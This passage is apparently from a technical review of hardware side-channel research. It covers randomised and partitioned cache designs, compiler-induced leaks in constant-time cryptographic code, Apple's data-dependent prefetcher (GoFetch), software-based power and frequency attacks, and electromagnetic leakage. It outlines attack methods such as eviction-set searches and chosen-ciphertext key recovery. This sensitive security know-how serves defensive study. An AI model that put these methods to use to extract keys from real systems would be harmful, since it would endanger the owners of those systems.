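In *CEASER*, Qureshi (2018) proposed encrypting each address with a secret key and using the result to pick the cache set. The cache gradually switches to a new key, moving one line for every 100 accesses. A 1-megabyte cache has 16,384 lines, so a full switch takes about 1.6 million accesses. In that time, an attacker using the L² search can examine only 1,280 addresses. That averages 1.25 addresses per set across 1,024 sets, but the attacker needs 17 in one set to cause an overflow. Qureshi estimated that CEASER would withstand more than 100 years of attack and slow programs by about 1%.

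He refuted this himself a year later with a faster search. The search takes 37L reads, so an attacker can examine about 44,000 addresses before the key changes, more than the cache can hold. CEASER would have to move 35 lines per 100 accesses to stop this attack, and more than 100 to stop a second one that exploits the rule for choosing which line to evict.

The journal article *Brutus* also rejects CEASER's security claims, and the proposed cipher gives good reason to. It uses only XORs and fixed rearrangements of bits, so encrypting an address x with a key k amounts to E(x) = Ax ⊕ Bk, where A and B are fixed matrices of zeros and ones. For two addresses x and y,

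E(x) ⊕ E(y) = A(x ⊕ y)

The key cancels out, so two addresses that share a set under one key share a set under every key, and an eviction set still works after the key changes. A stronger cipher would fix this, but it wouldn't stop the faster search.

### ScatterCache

Qureshi's next design, CEASER-S, divides the ways into two groups with separate keys, so each address has one possible set in each group. To be sure of pushing out a victim's line, the attacker needs addresses that collide with it in both groups. In a two-way cache with S sets, two random addresses do this with probability 1/S⁴ instead of 1/S². With 1,024 sets, that is about one in a trillion instead of one in a million.

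ScatterCache gives each way its own mapping, so an address in a 16-way cache has 16 possible places, and the cache picks one at random. The mapping also depends on which process is accessing the cache. *Evaluation of Cache Attacks on Arm Processors and Secure Caches* (2021) reports that this stops Flush+Reload, but not attacks that exploit collisions among the victim's own accesses.

The designers of both caches claimed to stop conflict attacks. *Randomized Last-Level Caches Are Still Vulnerable to Cache Side-Channel Attacks!* (2020) found that an attacker could easily build a usable eviction set before CEASER-S changed its mapping, and that ScatterCache's extra mappings did not remove the threat. Attackers can make do with addresses that only sometimes collide with the victim's. Purnal, Giner and colleagues, in *Systematic Analysis of Randomization-based Protected Cache Architectures*, use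 a method called Prime+Prune+Probe:

1. The attacker loads many addresses.
2. The attacker rereads them and drops any that push each other out, until the rest fit in the cache together.
3. The victim reads the target address. If one of the attacker's lines has now gone, it probably shared a place with the target.

*MIRAGE* (Saileshwar and Qureshi, 2020) cites an attack that needed fewer than 140,000 accesses to find addresses that evict a cache line from some of its possible locations in ScatterCache.

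### MIRAGE

Saileshwar and Qureshi argue that the earlier designs failed because they still chose the line to evict from a small group of candidates. In MIRAGE, a new line replaces one chosen at random from the whole cache. An eviction then reveals that someone loaded data, but not from which address.

Searching the whole cache on every read would be too slow, so MIRAGE stores the data separately from the tags, which record the address each line holds. Two keyed ciphers select two sets for each address, and its tag must be in one of them. A new tag goes into whichever set has more free entries and points to the data, which can be anywhere in the cache.

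A conflict happens only if both sets are full. Each holds 8 tags on average and has room for 14. For a set to grow from N tags to N + 1, the new address's other set must have at least N as well, so for nearly full sets the probability is roughly squared at each step:

Pr(N + 1) ≈ 8/(N + 1) × Pr(N)²

The chance that a set holds 14 tags is about 10⁻¹⁷, and the chance that both sets are full is the square of that, 10⁻³⁴. At one new line per nanosecond, there would be one conflict in about 10¹⁷ years. With room for only 13 tags, there would be a conflict every two years, and with 12, every 0.16 seconds. Simulating 10 trillion insertions confirmed the model up to 12 tags but produced no conflicts at 13 or 14, so 10¹⁷ years is an extrapolation.

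The estimate assumes that an attacker could build an eviction set after seeing a single conflict. It therefore applies to attackers of any skill, as long as the keys stay secret and the ciphers spread addresses evenly. A 2023 paper claimed to produce conflicts in MIRAGE, but *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (Cao and Saileshwar, 2025) attributes them to a faulty implementation of the cipher.

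### Measuring how full the cache is

MIRAGE's designers never claimed to hide how much of the cache a victim uses. An attacker can fill part of the cache, let the victim run and count how many of its own lines were evicted. *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* (2023) reported that this was enough to recover AES keys from a simulated MIRAGE cache.

Cao and Saileshwar traced the result to the simulation. It restarted the random number generator from the same value before each encryption, so the "random" evictions always came in the same order. With a different starting value each time, the evictions changed the attacker's timings by around 100,000 cycles, while the victim's activity changed them by only a few thousand, and the attack failed. Saileshwar helped design MIRAGE, so he has a stake in the dispute, but he and Cao published their corrected code.

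The original team replied in *Addendum* (Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). They ran the corrected version with two different keys and found a difference in the attacker's timings that would almost never arise by chance (p ≈ 10⁻¹²). This is evidence of a leak, but telling two known keys apart is much easier than recovering an unknown one, which they left for later work. So far, nobody has shown that an attacker can steal a key from a correctly simulated MIRAGE.

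Earlier evidence for occupancy attacks has also weakened. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, a well-known attack seemed to identify websites from cache occupancy until Cook and colleagues showed in 2022 that its signal came mainly from system interrupts.

Chakraborty and colleagues found that SassCache, a successor to ScatterCache, resisted their attacks best. It limits each security domain to part of the cache, which makes it partly a partitioned design.

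### The price of randomisation in hardware

Most of these results come from simulators. Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, built four designs into a RISC-V processor on a programmable chip and ran full benchmark programs on it. The processor's maximum clock speed fell by up to 35%, largely because of longer wiring and extra checks. Redesigning the slowest circuits recovered most of the lost speed.

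| Design | Initial loss of clock speed | Final slowdown, general programs | Final slowdown, graph processing | Extra chip area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterCache | 1% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| SassCache | 6% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| CEASER-S | 18% | 9% | 11% | 2% |
| MIRAGE | 35% | 13% | 15% | 14% |

Saileshwar and Qureshi had estimated that MIRAGE would cause a 2% slowdown and need 17% to 20% more cache storage. Commercial chips might do better than this prototype, but the simulations had left out a large part of the overhead.

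Newer designs are meant to use less storage. A comparison in *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of one of them, Avatar, at 1.5%. Wang and colleagues did not build Avatar, so its effect on clock speed is unclear. *SoK* (Bhatla, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of randomised caches, found that no single design feature gives comprehensive security and that only certain combinations work.

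### Why partitioning removes a channel

Suppose a cache has only four places, and a victim reads an address X only if a secret bit is 1. The attacker loads one address, lets the victim run, and then times a second read of that address.

| Cache | Slow read if the bit is 0 | Slow read if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a mapping the attacker knows | Never | Always |
| Randomised | Never | 1 time in 4 |
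| Partitioned, two places each | Never | Never |

The attacker can keep trying new addresses against the randomised cache. If the bit is 1, ten tries give a 94% chance of at least one slow read. Reaching 95% with 16,384 places would take about 49,000 tries, so a larger cache slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. The partitioned cache prevents it however many times the attacker tries, because it satisfies noninterference for an observer who sees only cache evictions.

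Way partitioning gives each domain some of the ways in every set. Some Intel processors have a version that restricts only where a program can place new lines. DAWG, a research design from 2018, also prevents a program from getting fast reads from another domain's ways, which defeats Flush+Reload. A 16-way cache can hold at most 16 domains at once, each with a sixteenth of the capacity. Page colouring, which time protection uses, works on existing processors. It has a similar limit on the number of domains, and it also divides main memory, so a domain with one of eight colours can use only an eighth of the machine's memory.

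Computer Architecture Today warns that partitioning can significantly slow programs that use a lot of memory as the number of cores grows. But the effect depends on which programs share the cache. In simulations by Ramkrishnan and colleagues, four mixes of programs ran 0.5% to 4.4% faster on their partitioned cache than on an ordinary one.

Strict partitioning has trouble with memory that two domains write to, such as a lock. If each domain has its own cached copy, every write by one must update or invalidate the other's copy, and the other domain can notice the delay. DAWG avoids this by effectively forbidding such sharing. MIRAGE can't hide the delay either, and its paper says programs shouldn't use shared writable memory for sensitive computations.

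Ramkrishnan and colleagues propose partitioning only the tags and keeping a single copy of the data. A read that finds the data through another domain's tag takes as long as a read from main memory, so the attacker can't tell the two apart. Sending every write to a shared line straight to the last-level cache hides the remaining timing difference, but it made programs that mostly write to shared data up to 23% slower. The default setting is much weaker, because it switches to this mode only after more than 100 revealing events on a page within a millisecond. Two programs that stayed just below the limit could keep producing up to 100,000 events per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in less than 3 milliseconds if each event carried one bit.

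### Shared hardware around the cache

Fixed partitions hide how much of the cache a victim uses, but if the system resizes partitions to suit demand, the new sizes can reveal that demand.

Ramkrishnan and colleagues leave several other shared parts out of their design's scope. Cores often reach the last-level cache over a shared ring. If two messages need the same stretch of the ring at once, one has to wait, so an attacker can detect a neighbour's traffic while reading only lines in their own partition. The path to memory, which time protection also leaves open between cores, leaks in the same way. The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent translations from program addresses to physical ones. Programs that share it can push out each other's entries, much as they do in a data cache.

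An operating system can flush the TLB when it switches between programs, but two threads running on a core at the same time would need separate parts of the TLB. The hardware could close the channels in the ring and the memory path by giving each domain fixed time slots, but a slot would be wasted whenever its domain had nothing to send. Randomising cache addresses does not help with any of these channels.

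### Combining defences

Even sound defences can undo each other. CEASER, for example, would defeat page colouring because it encrypts the address that gives a page its colour. Pages of different colours would then share cache sets, and the partition would disappear.

Ramkrishnan and colleagues found eight broken assumptions in their study of combined defences, so the problem is wider than this one pair. One defence they examined makes a read of data in another core's cache take as long as a read from memory. Another rejects any speculative read that would change the status of a line that another core holds, and makes the processor retry later. Unless the designers also hide the rejection, it could reveal that the other core holds the line, which the uniform delay is meant to conceal.

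### A guarantee for every shared level

A processor on sale with a written guarantee for every level that programs share would settle the matter. Those levels are the caches and the messages that keep them consistent, the TLBs, the links between cores and the path to memory. The manufacturer would have to state how many domains the guarantee covers and what happens when they share writable memory. A guarantee that held up under years of attack would support the closability claim. If it only set a maximum leak rate, it would support the cost claim.

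No processor on sale comes with a guarantee that its caches are free of leaks. Page colouring and Intel's way partitioning already work on commercial chips, but they cover only some of the shared cache levels. Wang and colleagues describe the practical deployment of randomised caches as "largely unexplored".

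## Whether constant-time code still protects secrets

Because caches leak, cryptographers rely on constant-time code, which must not use secrets to choose branches or memory addresses, or as inputs to variable-time instructions. Its total running time can still vary for other reasons, such as message length.

### Replacing a branch with a mask

Suppose a program has to return x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. The obvious code uses an "if", which compiles to a branch, and an attacker who finds out which way the branch went learns the bit. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, give the usual replacement:

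result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)

The mask is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The program can get it by calculating 0 − bit, which wraps round to all ones when the bit is 1. Here is the calculation for x = 1100 and y = 1010:

| Secret bit | Mask | x AND mask | y AND NOT mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1100 | 0000 | 1100 |
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 1010 | 1010 |

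The program reads both values and runs the same instructions whether the bit is 0 or 1. This hides the bit only if AND and OR each take the same time for all inputs. A processor that finished an AND early when one input was zero would reveal the mask. The programmer also has to assume that the compiler keeps the masks when it translates the source code into machine code, and that the processor does nothing else with the program's values.

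### Compilers that restore the branch

Compilers rewrite programs to make them faster. They have to preserve a program's results, but not its timing. LLVM, the toolkit behind the Clang compiler for C, can undo a masked selection in two steps:

1. An early stage finds the mask arithmetic and replaces it with a single "select" operation in LLVM's internal language.
2. A later stage translates "select" for a particular kind of processor. On 64-bit x86 it can use a conditional move, an instruction that picks a value without branching. On RISC-V it may use a branch.

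Compilers can introduce timing leaks into constant-time source code. This happened to HACL\*, a cryptographic library whose developers had formally verified that its source code had no such leaks. LLVM versions 13 to 15 added a secret-dependent branch on RISC-V and 32-bit x86 at every optimisation level except the lowest. The compiled program leaked even though the proof, which covered only the source code, remained valid.

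Schneider and colleagues tested eight libraries with 9 versions of the GCC compiler and 14 of LLVM, on six types of processor. They ran each compiled program in an emulator with different keys but the same random numbers, and checked whether the sequence of instructions or memory addresses changed. Of the 5,716 programs they managed to compile, 429 had a branch that depended on a secret and 368 had a memory access that did. Some may have had both, so between 7.5% and 13.9% had at least one leak.

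| Library | Leaks flagged | Example | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACL\* | 7,109 | Masked selection became a branch | LLVM on RISC-V and 32-bit x86 |
| Botan | 5,499 | Program skipped an addition if the carry was 0 | GCC on MIPS and 32-bit x86 |
| BearSSL | 507 | Masked selection became a choice between two addresses | LLVM on 64-bit x86 and Arm |
| BoringSSL | 224 | One compound condition became two branches | LLVM on 32-bit Arm, MIPS and 32-bit x86 |
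| Libsodium | 2 | | |

The totals are a poor way to rank the libraries, because the tool could flag the same piece of code more than 100 times in one test. It found no compiler-induced leaks in OpenSSL, WolfSSL or Mbed TLS, but this kind of testing can't prove they have none.

Schneider and colleagues did not check which leaks an attacker could exploit, and some may reveal nothing useful. The most common processors were also less affected than RISC-V, MIPS and 32-bit x86. However, newer compilers tended to introduce more leaks, with a sharp rise from LLVM 12 onwards, so a library that is safe today could start leaking after a compiler update even if its source code doesn't change. Leaks also appeared when the researchers made harmless-looking changes to code that had compiled safely, such as moving the mask into its own function.

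### A division in Kyber

Compilers can also break the rule against variable-time instructions, which Schneider and colleagues did not test. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) reports such a leak in the official reference code for Kyber, a key-exchange method meant to withstand quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST has standardised Kyber as ML-KEM.

Kyber decrypts a message to a list of numbers between 0 and 3,328, then turns each number t into a bit:

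bit = ⌊(2t + 1,664) / 3,329⌋ mod 2

For t = 100, the division gives 0 after rounding down, so the bit is 0. For t = 1,700 it gives 1, so the bit is 1. For t = 3,300 it gives 2, which is converted to a bit of 0. The values of t are secret, and division instructions take longer for some inputs than for others.

The code looked safe because compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, so a programmer who compiled it with ordinary settings and inspected the result would have found no division instruction. But GCC generally keeps the division when set to make the program as small as possible, a common choice for embedded devices. On 32-bit MIPS, GCC 14.1 kept it even when optimising for speed.

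After decrypting a message, Kyber encrypts it again to check that the sender produced the ciphertext correctly, and this step contains more divisions. An attacker can craft ciphertexts that decrypt to one message or another depending on a small part of the secret key. The time re-encryption takes reveals which message came out, and therefore that part of the key, and the attacker then repeats the process for the next part.

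Bernstein and colleagues ran an attack from another process on a Raspberry Pi 2. It exploited the division in decryption and recovered the key in all ten attempts, taking two to four hours each time. On a Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, they exploited the divisions in the second encryption. This attack took less than four minutes and also succeeded in all ten attempts. It still worked when a separate device did the timing.

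Maintainers quickly patched the libraries. Whether the compiler is to blame is debatable, since the source code did divide a secret number and the C standard doesn't specify how long division takes. Bernstein and colleagues adapted Valgrind, a tool that monitors running programs, to flag instructions whose timing can depend on secret data. They ran it on more than 1,000 implementations of cryptographic algorithms and found further potential leaks.

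### A selection that compilers leave alone

Cryptographers currently protect their masks from the compiler by writing parts of the program in assembly language, disguising the arithmetic or switching off optimisation, according to *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits. The company proposes a better way in *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025). The programmer would call a built-in function, `__builtin_ct_select`, with a condition and two values, and LLVM would skip the optimisations that could turn the selection into a branch.

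Researchers had proposed a similar function in 2018, but LLVM never adopted it. The new function was still under review in May 2026. It would handle cases like HACL\* if programmers rewrote their code to use it, but it would not remove a division like the one in Kyber.

### Values that look like addresses

Even perfectly constant-time machine code can leak secrets if the processor uses secret data as an address. The data-dependent prefetcher in Apple's M1 can do this, because it scans data for values that look like addresses and loads the memory they point to.

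*Augury* reported the discovery of this prefetcher in 2022. It seemed to activate only when a program went through a list of addresses and read the memory at each one, which constant-time cryptographic code rarely does. Two years later, *GoFetch*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, showed that loading a single value could activate it, even if the program had no list of addresses and never used the value as an address.

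When data enters the innermost cache, the prefetcher examines it in pieces of 8 bytes, the size of an address. It treats a piece as an address if it points into the same 4-gigabyte region of memory that the data came from. It then loads the cache line at that address and the next one, unless it has recently fetched that address. A second filter usually stops it from scanning the same data again until the data has left both levels of cache.

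This makes a masked selection dangerous even when the compiler leaves it alone. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a constant-time swap, which exchanges two lists, a and b, if a secret bit is 1:

1. The attacker sends the victim a value that looks like an address, and the victim puts it in b.
2. The victim does the masked swap. The value moves to a only if the bit is 1.
3. The attacker, running another program on the same machine, keeps pushing a out of the cache, so the victim has to load it again.
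4. If a now contains the value, the prefetcher loads the line it points to. The attacker detects this with Prime+Probe.

To steal an RSA key, the attacker has to find p, one of its two secret primes. The victim divides the attacker's ciphertext c by p and keeps the remainder. If c is smaller than p, the remainder is c itself, including any address-like values the attacker put in it. If c is larger, the remainder looks random and doesn't trigger the prefetcher. The attacker can therefore test whether c is smaller than p.

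Suppose p is 13, or 1101 in binary, and the attacker knows that it starts with 1. They try 1100 (12), which is smaller than p, so the second bit must be 1. Next they try 1110 (14), which is too large, so the third bit is 0. In the real attack, Chen and colleagues found the first 560 bits of a 1,024-bit prime this way and calculated the rest with a known mathematical method.

They attacked four constant-time programs on an M1. The times are averages over three runs:

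| Target | Time on the victim's machine | Calculation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048 bits (Go) | 49 minutes | Almost none |
| Diffie-Hellman, 2,048 bits (OpenSSL) | 2.3 hours | Almost none |
| Kyber-512 | 59 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Dilithium-2 signatures | 9.9 hours | 4.6 hours |

The Dilithium attack is much less practical than the others because it requires collecting 4 billion signatures beforehand, and its figures leave out the time this takes. All four attacks require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine and choose what the victim processes. OpenSSL's developers replied that they don't try to protect against attackers on the same machine, and the Go team considered the problem low in severity.

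The M2 and M3 have similar prefetchers. Intel's Raptor Lake has one too, but it became active only under the narrower conditions that Augury had described, so these attacks don't work there. According to the *GoFetch* website, software can switch off the prefetcher on the M3 and Raptor Lake. In April 2024, Hector Martin found an undocumented setting that does the same on the M1 and M2, but macOS didn't support it at the time. Cryptographic programs could run on the M1's slower, energy-saving cores, which don't have the prefetcher, but Apple could add it to those cores in a later chip without telling anyone.

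### Switches for data-independent timing

The settings that work on the M3 and Raptor Lake are part of the modes that Arm and Intel offer for constant-time code. Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022) promises that, in Intel's mode, listed instructions will take a number of clock cycles that doesn't depend on their data, and that this data won't affect how long other instructions take.

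The promise does not cover leaks through speculation, the addresses that a program uses, power consumption, or changes in clock speed, which the Hertzbleed attack exploits. Parts of the chip outside the core may also still behave differently for different data. Intel admits that on many processors from Skylake to Alder Lake, certain vector instructions can take up to one cycle longer for some data even with the mode on. Intel considers the difference too small to observe in most cases.

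On Intel's main processors before Ice Lake (2019), the listed instructions always behave as if the mode were on. From Ice Lake onwards, the mode is off when the processor starts. In January 2023, the Linux developer Eric Biggers warned in *Data operand dependent timing on Intel and Arm CPUs* that recent processors therefore no longer guaranteed constant timing by default, even for additions and XORs. He did not claim that all these instructions had started to leak.

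Linux developers considered turning Intel's mode on permanently. Dave Hansen of Intel asked them to wait, saying it "was not designed to be turned on all the time" and that Intel would probably narrow its definition. Only the kernel can switch the mode on, so Biggers asked what developers of cryptographic libraries should do in the meantime. The GoFetch website advises library developers to set the bit themselves, but on Intel they can't do this without help from the operating system. The mode is always on inside SGX enclaves, and a patch that SUSE distributes for the Xen hypervisor lets administrators turn it on for the whole machine.

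Arm's equivalent, DIT, stops FLOP but not SLAP on the M3. Ordinary programs can set it. It also disables the prefetcher on the M3, but not on the M1 or M2. RISC-V has an optional extension called Zkt, which doesn't have to be switched on. A processor that claims to support Zkt must always run a listed set of instructions in time that doesn't depend on their data. The list includes multiplication but not division, so Zkt would not have made Kyber's division safe.

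### Broken rules and missing promises

In the attacks on Kyber, the machine code broke the constant-time rules, so a programmer could have found the leak by checking the compiled program. On the M1, keys leaked even though the machine code followed the rules. Chen and colleagues say the contract between hardware and software needs to cover prefetchers of this kind. On this evidence, constant-time programming lacked a guarantee it needed, but its basic idea of keeping secrets away from anything observable is still sound.

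That distinction matters little to people whose keys are stolen, but constant-time code does make attacks harder. Yarom and Falkner needed only one signature to recover nearly all of a key from ordinary RSA code, while GoFetch needed most of an hour and hundreds of carefully chosen messages against constant-time code. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different machines.

A written guarantee is useful only if the manufacturer honours it in later chips. Intel's mode came with a promise about older processors, but Intel made the promised behaviour optional on newer ones. Programmers need a guarantee that binds future processors, covers every predictor and prefetcher, and includes speculative execution. They must also be able to switch on the protection wherever their code runs.

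Developers would then need a compiler proven to keep constant-time source code constant-time in the machine code. Researchers have built one by extending CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. Schneider and colleagues say that such compilers are rarely used because they support fewer processors and produce slower programs. Developers could instead check every compiled program and distribute only those that pass, but they would have to repeat the check for each processor and release.

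Constant-time code would have failed if attackers could still use timing to steal keys from a program built with such a compiler and run on a processor that kept such a guarantee. If several generations of these processors withstood determined attacks, the problem would have been the missing guarantees.

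## Whether software can read power use without touching the machine

Intel's promise of constant timing does not cover power consumption or changes in clock speed. Attackers once had to attach probes to a chip to measure its power use. Modern processors measure their own power use and adjust their speed to it, so a program can sometimes measure it without probes.

### Bits that change

Changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes energy. Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, in *PLATYPUS*, give the largest part of a processor's power as

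P = α · C · V² · F

where α is the probability that a wire switches, C is its capacitance, V is the supply voltage and F is the clock frequency. The data affects α. The number of bits that differ between two values is their Hamming distance, so overwriting 0101 with 1010 switches four bits, while overwriting it with 0101 switches none.

An attacker can exploit this by putting a known value where the processor will later write a secret. Suppose the secret is 0101:

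| Attacker's value | Bits that change when the secret replaces it |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 3 |
| 0100 | 1 |
| 0010 | 3 |
| 0001 | 1 |

The two low readings show that the secret has ones in the second and fourth places. In a real processor, the chip's other activity hides this difference, so the attacker has to average many measurements.

### PLATYPUS

Intel's processors use energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) to stay within their power limits. When Lipp and colleagues published PLATYPUS in November 2020, Linux had been letting any program read these counters. *Software-based Power Attacks* (Oberhuber, 2025) notes that Windows and macOS programs could read them only after an Intel driver was installed.

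The fastest counter updates every 50 microseconds, or every 150,000 cycles at 3 GHz, but one AES encryption takes at most hundreds of cycles. Lipp and colleagues therefore had the victim encrypt about 16 million blocks for each reading. For each byte of the key, they used each of the 256 possible values to predict how many bits would change in the last round of AES, then chose the value whose predictions correlated best with the readings.

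| Target | Access | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES in an SGX enclave, little other activity | Ordinary program | 26 hours | All 16 key bytes |
| AES in an SGX enclave, more realistic use | Ordinary program | 277 hours | 12 bytes, leaving 2³² possibilities to try |
| AES in the Linux kernel | Ordinary program | 50 hours | 15 bytes |
| RSA in an SGX enclave | Control of the host | 100 minutes | Complete key |

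The paper's introduction gives 26 hours for the kernel as well, but the experiment took 50. The RSA key was only 512 bits long, a quarter of the length of the one GoFetch attacked. To steal it, the host interrupted the enclave so that the same instruction kept restarting until the processor's voltage reading had time to update.

Linux now restricts the counters to administrators. This doesn't protect SGX, where the administrator may be the attacker, so Intel also changed its microcode. When SGX is enabled, the counters report less exact values, which makes it hard to tell apart two runs of the same instruction on different data.

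### Hertzbleed

These repairs hid the readings from programs, but the processor still adjusted its speed according to its power use. When it runs close to its limits, it lowers its clock frequency sooner if the data takes more energy to process. A constant-time program always takes the same number of cycles, but 3 billion cycles take 1 second at 3 GHz and 3.3 milliseconds longer at 2.99 GHz. Anyone who can time the program, even over a network, can therefore learn something about its power use.

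Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, in *Hertzbleed* (2022), used this to steal a complete key from constant-time versions of SIKE, then a candidate for quantum-resistant key exchange. The attacker sends a ciphertext built around a guess at one key bit. For one value of that bit, the intermediate results turn to zero and the victim does thousands of operations that use little power. For the other value, those operations use a lot. Intel's Jerry Bryant said the attack would take a few hours to a few days, according to crypto.news' *Intel and AMD CPU’s Hertzbleed Vulnerability Can Help Hackers Steal Crypto Keys*.

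Neither Intel nor AMD planned a microcode patch. Bryant said Intel did not believe the attack "to be practical outside of a lab environment", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Researchers find way to hack your CPU*. Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their SIKE software to reject the malicious ciphertexts, which slowed decryption by 5% and 11% respectively, according to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*. Switching off frequency boost, which lets a processor run above its base speed, kept the frequency fixed in the researchers' experiments, but they advise against it because it reduces performance so much. HKCERT's *New Hertzbleed side-channel attack affects Intel, AMD CPUs* reports that Intel maintains the leak can occur with boost off.

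Cryptographers later broke SIKE for unrelated reasons, but Hertzbleed appears to affect other cryptosystems too. *What is HertzBleed?*, a page of questions and answers, predicted that further demonstrations would extract many more secrets, and this has partly come true. In 2023, the Hertzbleed team reported that constant-time versions of ECDSA and Classic McEliece were affected. A survey, *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), describes an attack on lattice-based key exchange, the family that includes Kyber, but the attack recovered only hints about intermediate values. The survey also calls the frequency channel coarse and hard to exploit.

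A processor's clock frequency can reveal what the graphics hardware is calculating. In 2023, the Hertzbleed team used this in Chrome to let one website read pixels from another site displayed inside it. The same year, Taneja and colleagues independently showed that a graphics processor's own frequency changes with its work. Most web pages are safe from the pixel attack, and a site can prevent it by blocking other sites from displaying its pages.

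### Collide+Power

PLATYPUS and Hertzbleed steal keys from particular cryptographic programs. *Collide+Power* (2023), by Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues, describes an attack that does not depend on what the victim's program does with its data. The attacker fills part of a cache or buffer with known values and makes the victim's data pass through the same place.

The attack measures power use twice for each value, once with the value as it is and once with its bits inverted. If the secret is 0101, replacing 0100 with it changes one bit, and replacing the inverse, 1011, changes three. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the power that depends only on the secret, along with any noise common to both. This improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 8.8 on average.

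The attack is still extremely slow:

| What the attacker reads | How they measure power | Time per bit | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the victim keeps loading on the same core | RAPL | 12 minutes | 53 hours |
| Data the victim keeps loading on the same core | Changes in speed | 15 hours | 164 days |
| Data at a chosen kernel address (estimate) | RAPL | 14 days | 10 years |
| Data at a chosen kernel address (estimate) | Changes in speed | 2.9 years | 730 years |

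The paper's headline rate of 4.82 bits per hour comes from the first row, so it depends on counters that ordinary programs can no longer read. Kogler and colleagues also report 0.136 bits per hour for reading kernel memory, but in that test they strengthened the signal by filling a whole cache line with 128 copies of the same four bits.

Replacing keys every few weeks would defeat the second attack in the table. The schedule has to depend on elapsed time rather than use, because even an unused key could be leaking. Kogler and colleagues found the effect on nearly all of the 14 Intel and AMD processors they tested, and say that completely preventing power leakage in general-purpose processors is still an open problem. Better ways of loading the victim's data would speed up the attacks on kernel memory, but for now the cost claim is most convincing here.

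### PowerHooK and AMD's reply

An attacker who controls the host can get much cleaner measurements. AMD's SEV technologies encrypt virtual machines to protect them from the cloud provider. *PowerHooK* (Oberhuber, Unterguggenberger and colleagues, 2026) attacks these virtual machines from a malicious hypervisor, which makes a victim's instruction fail with a page fault. Before the processor handles the fault, it transiently executes some of the code that follows. The hypervisor can repeat the fault to make the processor run the same code many times and average out the noise.

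In an experimental set-up, 1,320 samples were enough for a power attack on AES in a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, the strongest version of AMD's SEV. The same researchers also recovered key bytes from OpenSSL's AES code, which always takes the same number of cycles.

AMD (2026) replied that this was another way to exploit known vulnerabilities. It said that the older SEV-ES was never meant to withstand a fully malicious hypervisor, and that SEV-SNP has a setting that restricts or disables the hypervisor's access to RAPL. The setting defends against the published attack, but the operator is the suspected attacker here, so customers need a way to verify that it is on.

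It also doesn't prevent a hypervisor from observing how long a guest's operations take, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, points out. In one of Kogler and colleagues' comparisons, measuring power through changes in speed took 133 times as many samples as measuring it through RAPL. If the same factor applied to PowerHooK, 1,320 samples would become about 176,000, which is hardly prohibitive. But the factor comes from a different attack on an Intel chip, so someone would have to test this estimate.

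AMD also recommends algorithms that resist power analysis. Many of these use masking, which splits a secret into random shares so that no single measurement depends on the secret. Lipp and colleagues warned that masking isn't enough on SGX if the attacker can repeat a single instruction at will.

### GATEBLEED

Processors also save power by switching off parts they aren't using. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) studied this in AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit that Intel builds into its server processors to speed up AI models. The longer AMX has been idle, the longer it takes to wake, up to about 20,000 cycles. A program on the same core can run one AMX instruction, time it, and work out how recently someone else used the unit.

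The length of time AMX is idle can reveal whether a model was trained on a particular example. Some models stop calculating early when they are confident of an answer, and models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. An early stop leaves AMX idle for longer. On one such Transformer language model, the attack correctly identified 78% of training examples and 84% of other examples, or 81% overall.

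That accuracy overstates the attack's usefulness when training examples are rare. If 10 of 1,000 candidates were in the training data, the attack would flag about 8 of them, along with 158 that were not. It did far better on an image classifier, with 99.7% accuracy and a 0.5% false alarm rate. It also always correctly identified which part of a "mixture of experts" model had handled an input. A model that always does the same amount of work would not leak information this way.

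Lenovo released firmware in June 2024 that deals with the most serious variants, though ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* reports the researchers' warning that a redesign could take years to reach users. Kalyanapu and colleagues prefer to fix the leak by switching AMX off whenever the processor changes programs, so that it is always in the same state when the next program runs. This uses 2% to 12% more power. Like flushing caches in time protection, it works because the leak comes from a state that the system can reset, whereas a reset can't stop a wire from using energy when it switches.

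### A chip that broadcasts its own leak

Switching currents also produce electromagnetic signals, which normally fade within centimetres or a few metres. Camurati, Poeplau and colleagues (2018), in *Screaming Channels*, found that some chips transmit them much further. Small wireless devices often have a processor and a radio on the same chip. Electrical noise from the processor gets into the radio, which amplifies it and transmits it along with the intended signal.

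Researchers recovered an AES key from a Bluetooth chip 10 metres away in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs stray radio waves. Later work succeeded at 15 metres in an ordinary office. The attacker needs an antenna nearby but no software on the device, so restricting what programs can read doesn't help. Chip designers could shield the radio from the processor, or the software could avoid encrypting while the radio is transmitting.

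### Changing the voltage to cause errors

In *Colliding Worlds*, Kogler (2024) notes that software can both monitor and control a processor's physical properties, such as voltage and frequency. An electrical signal has to get through a circuit before the next tick of the clock. Lowering the voltage slows the signal, and raising the frequency gives it less time. If the signal arrives late, the processor stores a wrong result.

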